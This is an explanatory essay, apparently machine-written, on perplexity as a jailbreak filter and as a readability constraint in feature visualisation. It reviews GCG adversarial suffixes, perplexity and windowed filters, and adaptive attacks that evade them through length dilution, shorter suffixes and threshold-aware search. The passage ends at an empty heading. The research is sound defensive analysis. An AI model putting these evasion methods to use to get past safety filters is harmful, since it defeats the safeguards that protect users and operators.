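# Perplexity as a jailbreak filter and as a readability constraint in feature visualisation

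## Perplexity and the two problems it is used for

Perplexity is a measure of how improbable a piece of text is under a given language model. Researchers first used it to compare models, since a better model assigns higher probability to real text it has never seen. In recent years, two groups have used it to evaluate the text instead. Security researchers reject incoming prompts whose perplexity is too high, because a common kind of automated attack on chatbots leaves gibberish in the prompt. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, search for prompts that strongly activate some component of a model, and they penalise high perplexity to keep those prompts readable.

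### From token probabilities to perplexity

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of an existing text is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that this product shrinks with every added token, so a long text tends to score lower than a short one. Taking an average per token makes texts of different lengths comparable.

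Cross-entropy is that average: the mean negative natural logarithm of the token probabilities, in units called nats. Perplexity is its exponential. For a text of n tokens t₁ to tₙ,

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{H}$$

If a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 4.61. These average 2.25 nats, and the perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 9.5. If the last token is replaced by one with probability 0.00001, its negative logarithm is 11.51, the average rises to 3.97 nats, and the perplexity rises to about 53. Making one token a thousand times less likely has multiplied the perplexity by 5.6, the fourth root of a thousand. In a text of 100 tokens, the same change would raise perplexity by only 7%, so a short burst of gibberish can have little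 effect on the perplexity of a long prompt.

Perplexity can also be read as a number of choices. A model that gives each of three colours a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any sequence of those colours. In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) compare this model with a second model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each. On a sequence of four reds and a blue, the second model's perplexity is 1.89, because red usually comes next. Similarly, a perplexity of 9.5 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had faced nine or ten equally likely tokens at each step.

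### Why two scores may not be comparable

Perplexity is computed from the probabilities that a language model, called the reference model, assigns to the tokens of a text, so the score depends on both the text and the model. The reference model need not be the model being protected or studied. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used each chatbot to score its own incoming prompts. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) likewise used one model, the open Pythia-12B, as both the model under study and the reference model, though they note that the reference model can be a different one if it shares the same tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens). They also found that larger reference models led to prompts that people understood more easily.

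A text's perplexity depends considerably on the model used to measure it. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and scored the same test articles with each. Perplexity was 962 with the model that ignored context, 170 with the one that used the previous word, and 109 with the one that used the previous two, although the articles were equally readable each time.

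Perplexity also depends on the tokeniser, because it is based on an average over tokens and different tokenisers split the same text into different numbers of them. Suppose two models both assign a rare word a total of 6 nats. If one tokeniser keeps the word whole, its perplexity is e⁶, about 403. If the other splits it in two, the average is 3 nats per token and the perplexity is about 20. Real differences between whole texts are smaller. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a comparison of 19 models on Wikipedia text, puts the effect of tokenisation at up to 21.6%. For text in a script that a model has not learned, *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes how splitting the text into more tokens can lower perplexity by reducing the average improbability per token, even though the model has no real knowledge of the language.

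This problem has no easy fix. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens has a perplexity of exactly V on every text, so a smaller vocabulary gives a lower perplexity without any learning. The usual fix is to divide the total negative log-probability by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) tested this on untrained models scoring English web text and found that the scores still depended on vocabulary size, with a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens scoring best.

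The third problem is length, which probably matters most for prompts. Averaging removes the penalty on long texts, but the first few tokens of any text are hard to predict because little or nothing comes before them, and in a short text they make up much of the average. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, scored good Wikipedia prose with the large version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Most texts under 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and scores stabilised only beyond about 100 tokens. Two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and 187.9 separately, and 60.6 when joined. The score also changes with the amount of context the model is given, even when the text and model stay the same. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports 19.44 for GPT-2 on a Wikipedia test set when the text is processed in separate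 blocks, and 16.44 when the blocks overlap so that most tokens have more text before them.

This is why a perplexity that looks high may be normal. Thompson and colleagues worked with 12-token prompts and measured how real text of that length scores under Pythia-12B. Slices of the Pile, a large public collection of English text, averaged 3.7 nats with a standard deviation of 1.1. That average corresponds to a perplexity of about 40, and one standard deviation above it corresponds to about 121. A threshold set on long documents would reject a lot of normal 12-token text.

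Papers in this field call a text fluent when its cross-entropy under the reference model is low. They use fluency in this sense as a proxy for human readability, but the proxy is imperfect even when nobody is trying to exploit it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each of their Wikipedia texts twelve times, average perplexity fell from 412 to under 5. A few extreme texts inflate the first average, but perplexity rose for essentially none of the 2,786 texts. In a related test, deleting only the final punctuation mark, which hardly troubles a reader, raised the average from 169 to 280.

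### Adversarial suffixes

Companies train their chatbots to refuse certain requests. An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to such a request so that the model answers it anyway. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of a widely used catalogue of software security risks, describes the string as seemingly meaningless. Jain and colleagues likewise observe that when an attack puts no constraint on the string's wording, the string is typically gibberish and has high perplexity. A perplexity filter therefore flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold, either over the whole prompt or in some window of it.

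The suffixes are gibberish because the search doesn't reward fluency and nearly all possible strings are nonsense. A program tries changes to the suffix and keeps those that bring the model closer to answering, whether or not the result is grammatical or makes sense. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known such search, replaces one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁶ possible sequences of 12 tokens. If ordinary English offers about 40 plausible continuations at each step, as the Pythia figure suggests, about 10¹⁹ of those sequences read like English, or roughly one in 10³⁷. This estimate is crude, but no plausible correction would change the conclusion.

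Fluent strings that work may well exist all the same. A search has to have some reason to look for them.

### Feature visualisation

Interpretability researchers ran into the same difficulty earlier, with images. A neural network computes its output through layers of units, or neurons, each of which produces a number, its activation, that depends on the input. Feature visualisation constructs an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron, or some other component, to learn what that component responds to. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) sets out the method for GoogLeNet, a network that classifies images. The procedure starts from random noise and repeatedly computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, then adjusts all the pixels to raise it. The argument for optimising an input, rather than searching a collection of photographs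 for those that activate the neuron most, is that optimisation separates what causes the activation from what often appears alongside the cause in photographs.

Without constraints, the procedure produces an unrecognisable image full of noise and fine repetitive patterns, which make the neuron respond strongly but never occur in real life. Olah and his co-authors connect these patterns with adversarial examples, the inputs that attackers design to fool image classifiers. By their account, most of the notable work on feature visualisation consists of ways to push the search towards natural-looking images. Some researchers penalised differences between neighbouring pixels or blurred the image at every step, which suppressed noise but also real edges. Others shifted and rotated the image slightly during the search, which left only patterns robust to such changes. The strongest approach was to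 train a second model on real images and keep the search close to images to which that model assigns high probability.

A learned model of this kind gave the most photorealistic results, but when the picture looks like a dog, it may be hard to know whether the dog came from the neuron or from the learned model, which would have made almost anything look like a photograph of something. A reference model that scores a prompt's fluency is the same type of constraint, so the same doubt applies to it.

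### Moving the method to text

The method was hard to apply to text for a more basic reason. The search can change a pixel from green to red gradually, following the activation upwards through valid intermediate colours, but there is no word halfway between "green" and "red". Bäuerle and Wexler, in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to get round this with BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. A model represents each token internally as a vector of continuous numbers. One could adjust those vectors freely, but the result may lie nowhere near the vector of any actual token. Bäuerle and Wexler therefore fed BERT weighted mixtures of tokens and gradually shifted the weights until a single token dominated at each position.

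The method worked for some neurons and not for others, and less often for whole sentences than for single words. One run raised the activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence quickly turned into gibberish. Every run began from one of the ten most activating sentences in a large corpus and was free to improve on it, yet many ended with a lower activation than they started with. In one case the best word for the neuron was "hands", but the tightening process gave it a very low weight early on, could not bring it back, and finished with a choice among three word fragments that barely activated the neuron. In another, the word "for" activated a neuron strongly while the words with the most similar vectors did not, so a gradual search had no steady rise in activation to follow. Earlier researchers had moderate success with smaller models.

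Feature visualisation can target either a single neuron or a direction, meaning a particular combination of many neurons' activations. The method is the same for both, since each yields a number that a search can try to raise. A single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Olah and his co-authors show one in GoogLeNet that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to car bodies. Directions are an alternative, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that learns a large set of them, trained so that only a few are active for any given input. Each learned direction is called an SAE latent, and researchers hope that a latent will correspond to one recognisable concept more often than a neuron does.

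A search method that could handle text eventually came from research on attacks. Thompson and colleagues adapted GCG, which searches over actual tokens instead of mixtures, to target a model's internals, and added cross-entropy to the objective to favour fluent prompts. In their view, an attack and a feature visualisation differ mainly in whether the target is the model's output or something inside the model.

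A security team computes perplexity on text that strangers have written and rejects whatever scores too high. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes this defence as suited only to attacks that people cannot interpret. An interpretability team computes perplexity on text that its own search generates, and steers the search towards lower scores. If a search can lower the score in this way, it is unclear what either team can conclude from a low score, whether about a submitted prompt or about the feature being studied.

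## A GPT-2 filter that also looks at prompt length

Research on perplexity filters began in August 2023, about a month after the paper that introduced GCG. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used the code released with GCG to generate a large set of adversarial prompts, scored them with GPT-2, and compared the scores with those of ordinary prompts. GPT-2 was far weaker than the chatbots that GCG attacked, but the reference model only has to assign gibberish a low probability, and a small model takes little compute to run on every incoming prompt.

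### The prompts

Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 attack prompts, each made of a harmful request and a suffix. They added 79 jailbreaks that people had written by hand and shared as ways of getting past GPT-4's refusals. A hand-written jailbreak typically sets up a role-play or a fictional scenario, and it reads as normal prose. The benign prompts came from seven public datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Prompts |
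|---|---|---|
| DocRED | Passages of several sentences | 998 |
| SuperGLUE (BoolQ) | A passage and a yes/no question | 3,270 |
| SQuAD v2 | A passage and a question about it | 11,873 |
| Open-Platypus | Science and reasoning questions | 24,926 |
| Puffin | What people typed in conversations with GPT-4 | 6,994 |
| Tapir | Instructions of the kind used to train chatbots | 116,862 |
| Instructional code search | Instructions about Python code | 10,000 |

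Two-thirds of the roughly 175,000 prompts come from Tapir, so any overall false-alarm rate on this collection mostly reflects that one dataset. Alon and Kamfonas also put a fixed English instruction in front of each SuperGLUE and SQuAD passage, and this added fluent text probably made those prompts easier to recognise as benign than real ones would be.

### High scores for attacks and for some ordinary prompts

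Nearly 90% of the generated attacks had a perplexity above 1,000. On a plot of perplexity against length, the generated prompts form two clusters, and the low-perplexity cluster consists of the prompts the search started from. These prompts failed when Alon and Kamfonas tried them, so the 90% figure probably understates the share of working attacks with a perplexity above 1,000.

Some benign prompts scored even higher, including short phrases, code, mathematics and text in languages other than English. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* gives a similar list of naturally high-scoring content. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English web pages, which explains the high scores for other languages. One-word messages such as "thanks" and "continue" got no score because GPT-2 had no earlier text from which to predict their only token.

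Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when most prompts are benign. In this collection, benign prompts outnumber attacks by about 118 to 1. A filter that flagged 1% of the benign prompts would raise about 1,750 false alarms, more than the total number of attacks.

### Two thresholds and a classifier

Alon and Kamfonas compared filters by their F2 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, with recall, the share of attacks that the filter flags. With precision P, recall R, and counts of attacks caught (TP), attacks missed (FN) and false alarms (FP),

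$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P+R} = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}$$

The F2 score gives recall more weight than precision, on the view that missing an attack is worse than blocking an innocent prompt. A filter with 50% precision and 90% recall has an F2 of 78%, while one with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F2 of 55%.

Raising the threshold from 400 to 1,000 increased F2 from 83.3% to 87.2%. A higher threshold can't catch more attacks, so the improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. By the F2 formula, the filter must have raised at least five fewer false alarms for each additional attack it missed.

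The best result, 94.2%, came from a classifier that used both perplexity and length in tokens. Alon and Kamfonas trained it with LightGBM, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A threshold on perplexity separates flagged from accepted prompts with a single straight line, while the classifier's boundary can take almost any shape, so it can accept a high perplexity at one length that it would reject at another.

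The classifier caught none of the 23 hand-written jailbreaks in the test set. Alon and Kamfonas say that every attack it missed was hand-written, but their results table also shows four generated attacks that got through. Missing the hand-written jailbreaks barely lowers the F2 score, because they make up only about 5% of the attacks in the data. With this mix, a filter that caught every generated attack, missed every hand-written one and raised no false alarms would score 95.7%, and the classifier's score was already close to that maximum.

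Length didn't help with the hand-written jailbreaks because they overlap heavily with SQuAD prompts in both length and perplexity. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a later LessWrong post written as a course project, repeated the GPT-2 measurements and matched the original perplexities for these jailbreaks to within about 0.2%. Most of them had a perplexity between 20 and 60 and a length between 50 and 1,200 tokens, while SQuAD prompts are most common at perplexities of 20 to 50 and lengths of 150 to 300 tokens. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found that a different perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 test records involving fluent jailbreaks.

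### Why length matters

Alon and Kamfonas had noticed a pattern among the generated attacks: the longer the prompt, the lower its perplexity, with the points lying close to a straight line when both axes were logarithmic. The LessWrong post explains this as a consequence of averaging. The logarithm of perplexity is an average over tokens, so the value for a whole prompt is an average of the values for its parts, weighted by their lengths. For a request r of n_r tokens followed by a suffix s of n_s tokens,

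$$\ln \text{PPL}(r+s) = \frac{n_r \ln \text{PPL}(r) + n_s \ln \text{PPL}(s)}{n_r + n_s}$$

The formula is exact if the reference model has the request in its context when it scores the suffix. If the model scores the suffix alone, the formula is an approximation, because the request may change the probabilities of some of the suffix's tokens.

The post tests this explanation by simulating prompts from just four quantities, with some random variation in each: a request of about 14.5 tokens at a perplexity of 10, and a suffix of about 28 tokens at 25,000. The simulated prompts overlapped the real attacks almost exactly. At those average values, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 1,700, far below that of the suffix alone. Lengthening the request to 20 tokens would bring the whole prompt's perplexity under 1,000.

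The effect is larger when the suffix is less extreme. Suppose that a suffix has 20 tokens at a perplexity of 5,000 and that the text before it is ordinary prose at a perplexity of 30. The score of the whole prompt then depends on how much prose there is:

| Ordinary tokens before the suffix | Perplexity of the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 |
| 15 | about 560 |
| 50 | about 130 |
| 100 | about 70 |
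| 500 | about 37 |

With 15 ordinary tokens in front of a 20-token gibberish suffix, a threshold of 400 catches the prompt but a threshold of 1,000 misses it. With 50 ordinary tokens in front of the same suffix, both thresholds miss it. With 500, the prompt scores so close to ordinary prose that any threshold low enough to catch it would also reject a large share of normal text. The LessWrong post found the same effect in real attacks, using public collections of GCG prompts up to almost 2,000 tokens long. As the length approached 1,000 tokens, prompts with an optimised suffix became hard to tell apart from prompts that still had the search's starting text in its place.

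The averaging formula also suggests that the LightGBM classifier learned a narrow band in which each prompt length goes with a particular range of perplexities. Attack prompts lie along this band because GCG suffixes have a nearly constant length. A three-word phrase could easily have a perplexity of 2,000 too, but it would lie well outside the band, so the classifier can let it through. If this is right, the classifier partly detects the usual length of a GCG prompt, and it might miss an attack with a much longer request or a suffix of a different length.

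### Scoring parts of a prompt

If averaging over the whole prompt hides the suffix, a filter can score parts of the prompt separately. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a software library for adding safety checks to chatbots, does this for prompts of more than 20 words. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, it uses the large version of GPT-2 to compute one perplexity for the beginning of the prompt and another for the end, and flags the prompt if either exceeds 1,845.65. NVIDIA reports that this catches 49 of 50 GCG attacks and flags only 0.04% of other prompts. However, NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50 attacks, so the catch rate follows from that choice and is weak evidence about new attacks. NVIDIA also warns of significantly more false alarms on code and on languages other than English, the same weakness that Alon and Kamfonas had found.

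The library's second check uses length in the opposite way. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, which picks out long, fluent prompts such as hand-written jailbreaks. At the default threshold, it catches 31% of the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's test data and wrongly flags 7.4% of the other prompts. Many of the false alarms resembled the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot, which are naturally long and well written. Length therefore helps somewhat in identifying hand-written jailbreaks, but not enough to make a usable filter by itself.

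Soon after Alon and Kamfonas published, Jain and colleagues tested another option, which is to score every window of a fixed number of tokens. The smallest possible window is a single token, whose negative log-probability is called its surprisal. Ordinary writing contains plenty of high-surprisal tokens, such as names and rare words, so a filter that flagged every one would be useless. A GCG suffix differs from ordinary writing because it contains many of them close together.

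Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, built a detector on this difference. It gives each token xᵢ a label cᵢ, which is 1 if the token belongs to an adversarial string and 0 if it is ordinary text. The best labelling is the one that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid c_i) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |c_{i+1} - c_i| + \mu \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

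For an ordinary token, p is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to it given the preceding text. For an adversarial token, p is the same for every printable token in the vocabulary, as if the attacker had picked tokens at random. The first term favours the adversarial label wherever GPT-2 gives a token a lower probability than random picking would. The second term adds a penalty of λ each time the label changes, and the third adjusts for how common adversarial text is expected to be.

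With the default λ of 20, labelling a suffix at the end of a prompt adds a penalty of 20, since the label changes only once. Labelling one strange word in the middle of a sentence adds a penalty of 40, because the label has to change back afterwards. The detector would flag that word by itself only if GPT-2 gave it a probability of around 10⁻²² or lower, assuming a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A long run of improbable tokens can easily outweigh the penalty, because each token contributes a little. The detector leaves out the surprisal of the first token, which is high in any text.

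A second version of the detector outputs probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. For one harmful request, it gives a 0.99997 probability that the prompt contains no adversarial string. Attaching a GCG suffix to the request lowers that probability to about 10⁻²⁷.

Hu and colleagues tested both versions on 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 without. With the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, both versions classified every prompt correctly. The F1 score for identifying individual suffix tokens, which weights precision and recall equally, was 0.94 with the default settings and 0.98 after tuning. Llama 2 models raised it above 0.99. The test was made easier by using only plain natural-language requests as the prompts without a suffix, leaving out the code, mathematics and short phrases that had caused Alon and Kamfonas's false alarms. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that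 their method assumes attacks have high perplexity, and that it might need revision if attackers start to generate them differently.

### Surprisal relative to entropy

A token can have high surprisal either because the model gave most of the probability to other tokens it favoured, or because it spread the probability thinly over many tokens. Entropy, the average surprisal under the model's predicted distribution, distinguishes the two cases. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely to come next, each has a surprisal of 6.9 nats, and the entropy is also 6.9 nats. If one token has a probability of 99% and ten others share the rest equally, each of the ten also has a surprisal of 6.9 nats, but the entropy is only 0.08 nats.

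The LessWrong post proposes subtracting entropy from surprisal and dividing by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so that most values fall between −1 and 1. Text sampled from the model's own probabilities averages zero on this measure. In the post's GCG prompts, typical values were about −0.2 for the requests and 0.5 for the suffixes, with little overlap. The measure might also reduce false alarms on unfamiliar material, as long as the model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty there. The post reports no detection rates. Surprisal alone also separated the two parts well, at about 0.4 and 0.9 on the same scale. Subtracting entropy added little because it was similar in requests and suffixes.

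More recently, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) detected suffixes from entropy alone in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. Their detector takes the median entropy over the chatbot's standing instructions as a baseline and keeps a running total of how far each later token's entropy lies above or below it. The total resets to zero whenever it would become negative, and the detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A small rise in entropy that lasts for many tokens therefore adds up, while a brief spike has little effect on the total.

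This doesn't necessarily conflict with the LessWrong post, which reported little difference in entropy between request and suffix. The running total can pick up differences too small to see when comparing individual tokens. The attacks also differed. Only 200 of Alshaalan and Rodrigues's 1,012 adversarial prompts came from GCG, and many of the others came from methods that favour fluent text. On Llama 2 7B, 79.6% of their detector's alarms fell inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for filters that score perplexity in windows.

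## A threshold filter tested against an attacker who knows about it

Alon and Kamfonas tested their filter on suffixes from a search that did not optimise for low perplexity, and Hu and colleagues did the same with theirs. An attacker who knows about a filter can change the search to get past it. Adaptive tests allow for such changes, and Jain and colleagues ran an early one on two simple perplexity filters.

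### The whole-prompt rule and the windowed rule

The experiments used five open chatbots with six or seven billion parameters each: Vicuna, Falcon, Guanaco, ChatGLM and MPT. The plain rule applies one threshold to the perplexity of the whole prompt. The windowed rule cuts the prompt into consecutive chunks of ten tokens and flags the prompt if any chunk's perplexity is above a second threshold.

The windowed rule keeps long prompts from diluting the suffix's score. If a suffix has 20 tokens, at least one ten-token chunk contains only suffix tokens, and that chunk's score stays high however much prose comes before it.

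To set the thresholds, Jain and colleagues scored the harmful requests in a standard collection called AdvBench, without any suffixes. They used the highest perplexity of any request as the plain filter's threshold and the highest perplexity of any chunk as the windowed filter's. Neither filter therefore flags any of these requests without a suffix. The windowed threshold can't be lower than the plain one, because a prompt's log perplexity is an average of its chunks' log perplexities and so can't exceed the largest of them.

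*Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) reports perplexities between about 5.6 and 320 for AdvBench requests and above 6,000 for most GCG prompts, a gap wide enough to make unmodified suffixes easy to catch. Jain and colleagues optimised 20-token suffixes against Vicuna and Guanaco together and then tested them on all five chatbots. The plain filter missed 1% of them on ChatGLM and essentially none on the other four, and the windowed filter missed essentially none on any of the five.

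### What the filters cost ordinary users

To count false alarms, Jain and colleagues ran both filters on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions for testing how well chatbots do what users ask. These are the shares that passed:

| Chatbot | Passed the plain filter | Passed the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| Falcon | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Guanaco | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| ChatGLM | 95.7% | 97.5% |
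| MPT | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| Average | 93.7% | 91.1% |

On ChatGLM and MPT the windowed filter flagged fewer instructions than the plain one, which is possible because its threshold is higher. Jain and colleagues say that filtering rejects about one benign prompt in ten, a rate they call untenable. That is closer to the windowed filter's figure, but even with the plain filter, someone who sent ten prompts would have a roughly even chance of having at least one rejected, assuming each prompt independently carried the average risk.

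Much of this is probably due to AdvBench, whose requests are mostly single English sentences phrased in similar ways. Their highest perplexity is therefore low compared with that of real user messages. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) calibrated a plain filter on 5,000 English messages from real chatbot conversations. The threshold that would reject 10% of them was 245 for Mistral 7B and 536 for Qwen2.5 7B, with two Llama 3 models in between. An AdvBench maximum of about 320 falls inside this range, so a false-alarm rate of several per cent is to be expected.

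A defender who only wants to stop unmodified suffixes can do so while blocking far fewer ordinary prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) used windows of 16 tokens and set the threshold so that the filter blocked 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. The filter still blocked all 100 harmful prompts that carried a suffix, but they all carried the same one, so the test doesn't show how well it catches others. On 500 more benign prompts, drawn from two sets, it added no refusals to those the chatbot already made. A higher threshold is also easier for an attacker to stay below.

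Jain and colleagues suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences, or using the flags to help identify malicious users, instead of rejecting the prompts outright. One such defence they tested was paraphrasing, in which a second model rewrites the prompt before the chatbot answers it. This reduced the success rate of GCG suffixes on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests with no suffix. Paraphrasing every prompt lowered the quality of the chatbots' answers by about 10% on Vicuna and 15% on Guanaco. If the defender paraphrased only the flagged tenth of prompts, the average loss would be nearer 1%, assuming that those prompts suffer no more from rewriting than others do.

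### Adding perplexity to the attack's objective

GCG normally minimises one quantity, which we can call L_target. It is low when the chatbot is likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. For the adaptive test, Jain and colleagues added a second quantity, L_ppl, which is low when the prompt has low perplexity:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{ppl}}$$

With α at 0 this is ordinary GCG, and with α at 1 the search optimises only for fluency. For α between 0 and 1, a token replacement that raises L_target by one unit improves the total only if it lowers L_ppl by more than (1 − α)/α units. That is 19 units when α is 0.05, nine when it is 0.1 and four when it is 0.2. Feature visualisation uses an objective of the same form, with a feature's activation in place of the attack's loss.

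Jain and colleagues tried six weights from 0 to 1 on 100 AdvBench requests. At a weight of 0.1, nearly all the attacks passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At larger weights, the attack succeeded less often than the same requests with no suffix. Vicuna answered about 5% of these bare requests and Guanaco 31%. Bare requests pass both filters by construction, so a suffix is worth adding only if it raises the success rate above those figures.

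The length of the suffix mattered too. At the same weight of 0.1, Jain and colleagues compared three lengths:

| Suffix length | Attack success without a filter | Passed the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

A successful attack has to pass the filter and work, and these two columns don't show how often both happened. For ten-token suffixes, the joint rate could be anything from 0 to 32%. It would be about 17% if passing and working were independent, but it is probably lower, because the suffixes that the search made most fluent probably lost most of their effect.

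Still, halving the length improved both numbers with no change to the optimiser, and there are two plausible reasons. First, a search with a fixed budget covers a larger share of the possible suffixes when there are fewer tokens to choose, and Jain and colleagues note that a longer string does not guarantee a better attack. Second, a ten-token suffix will usually straddle two chunks and share each with ordinary words, which lower the chunk's perplexity. If half of a chunk has a perplexity of 5,000 and the other half 30, the whole chunk scores about 390.

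### Was the search too weak?

Jain and colleagues attribute the result to the optimiser. They would expect a search over images, where changes can be gradual, to satisfy a combined objective quickly. GCG already needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, and the search here was limited to 513,000 model evaluations. They concluded that the text optimisers of 2023 could not produce attacks that both succeeded and had low perplexity, and wrote that this weakness might or might not change rapidly.

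The experiment directly shows only that GCG failed with this objective and this budget. The objective may be partly responsible. A prompt passes the filter once its perplexity is below a threshold, but the weighted sum keeps rewarding lower perplexity after that, even when this makes the attack less effective. The attacker also may not need a fluent suffix.

### The Purple Problem

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) defines a harmful output as any output containing the word "purple". The definition is deliberately silly, but nobody can dispute whether a reply violates it, so every failure can be attributed to the defence rather than the definition.

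They trained three chatbots of about seven billion parameters each to avoid the word, and the models avoided it on all 285 test questions. GCG suffixes then made the models say it almost every time. They next added a plain perplexity filter, which caught every suffix. Its threshold was the highest perplexity of any ordinary question, much as in the earlier study.

Kim and colleagues then adapted the attack to the filter by adding predictable, ordinary prose to the prompts. Almost every attack prompt now had a lower perplexity than any of the natural questions. The share of attacks the defence stopped fell from 100% to 0% on an instruction-trained Llama, 6.7% on Vicuna and 24.2% on Llama 2. Since nearly all the prompts passed the filter, most of the attacks that still failed on Llama 2 probably did so because the extra prose weakened the suffix.

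The suffixes were still gibberish. The prompts scored well because of length dilution, and producing them didn't require a better optimiser. This is a serious problem for the plain filter. In the 2023 test, getting past it had at least made the attack much weaker, but that weakening now looks like a consequence of how Jain and colleagues set up the search. Kim and colleagues didn't test a windowed filter, and length dilution should help less against one because adding prose elsewhere in a prompt has little effect on the scores of the chunks that contain the suffix.

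I would also discount one of their conclusions, that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop this attack.

On the paper's own data, a rule that flagged unusually low perplexity would catch nearly all of the attack prompts, because they scored below every natural question. The rule would fail in practice because it would also flag the long, predictable documents that real users paste in. The natural prompts in this data were all single short questions. An attacker could also add less prose to keep the prompt's perplexity within the normal range.

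### A different search against the windowed filter

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) tested the windowed filter and argue that the 2023 result had created a false sense of security. They used a stronger attack based on random search, and treated the filter as a pass-or-fail condition instead of adding perplexity to the objective. Against Llama 2 7B, on 50 harmful requests, the attack succeeded 90% of the time with no filter and 62% with the windowed filter. The same prompts also all passed a whole-prompt filter.

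Changing the objective seems to matter even for GCG. Boreiko and colleagues also built a filter that computes perplexity without a neural network, using how often pairs of adjacent tokens occur in a very large body of text. It stopped nearly all ordinary GCG attacks. When GCG had to satisfy the filter during its search, its average success rate across ten models was 24%, compared with 28% without the filter.

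However, these filters were far more lenient than the ones from 2023. Boreiko and colleagues chose thresholds that let 99.9% of benign text through. For the windowed filter on Llama 2, that meant a perplexity of 5,000, so attack prompts could pass without becoming readable. When they tightened the token-pair filter to pass only 95% of benign text, the random-search attack struggled to exceed a 25% success rate. A filter as strict as the 2023 ones might therefore still stop most of these attacks on Llama 2, but at roughly the false-alarm rate that Jain and colleagues had called untenable.

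The two groups also disagree about what counts as a defence. Jain and colleagues think defences should be judged against attackers with limited computing power, so a filter that makes attacks take much more computation is valuable even if it can be beaten. Boreiko and colleagues think security that depends on how much computation the search takes is only obscurity. In their test, getting past the windowed filter took about seven times as much computation as attacking with no filter, which would deter few serious attackers.

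As Kim and colleagues point out, a failed attack can only put an upper limit on how strong a defence is, because the next attack may do better. The 2023 test varied the weight and the suffix length but kept one optimiser and one form of objective, so its low success rates apply only to that combination, not to the filter in general. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) found that researchers usually test defences on fixed sets of attacks or with weak optimisers that take no account of the defence. None of the 12 defences they examined withstood stronger adaptive attacks.

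A defence that holds up against one strong adaptive attack may be weaker against another. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a guard model, a separate network that classifies prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. An adaptive search succeeded 74% of the time on the undefended chatbot and 3% of the time with the guard model in place. A second attack, in which another language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time against the guarded chatbot with one-thirtieth of the search budget.

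## How filters fare when adversarial text is fluent

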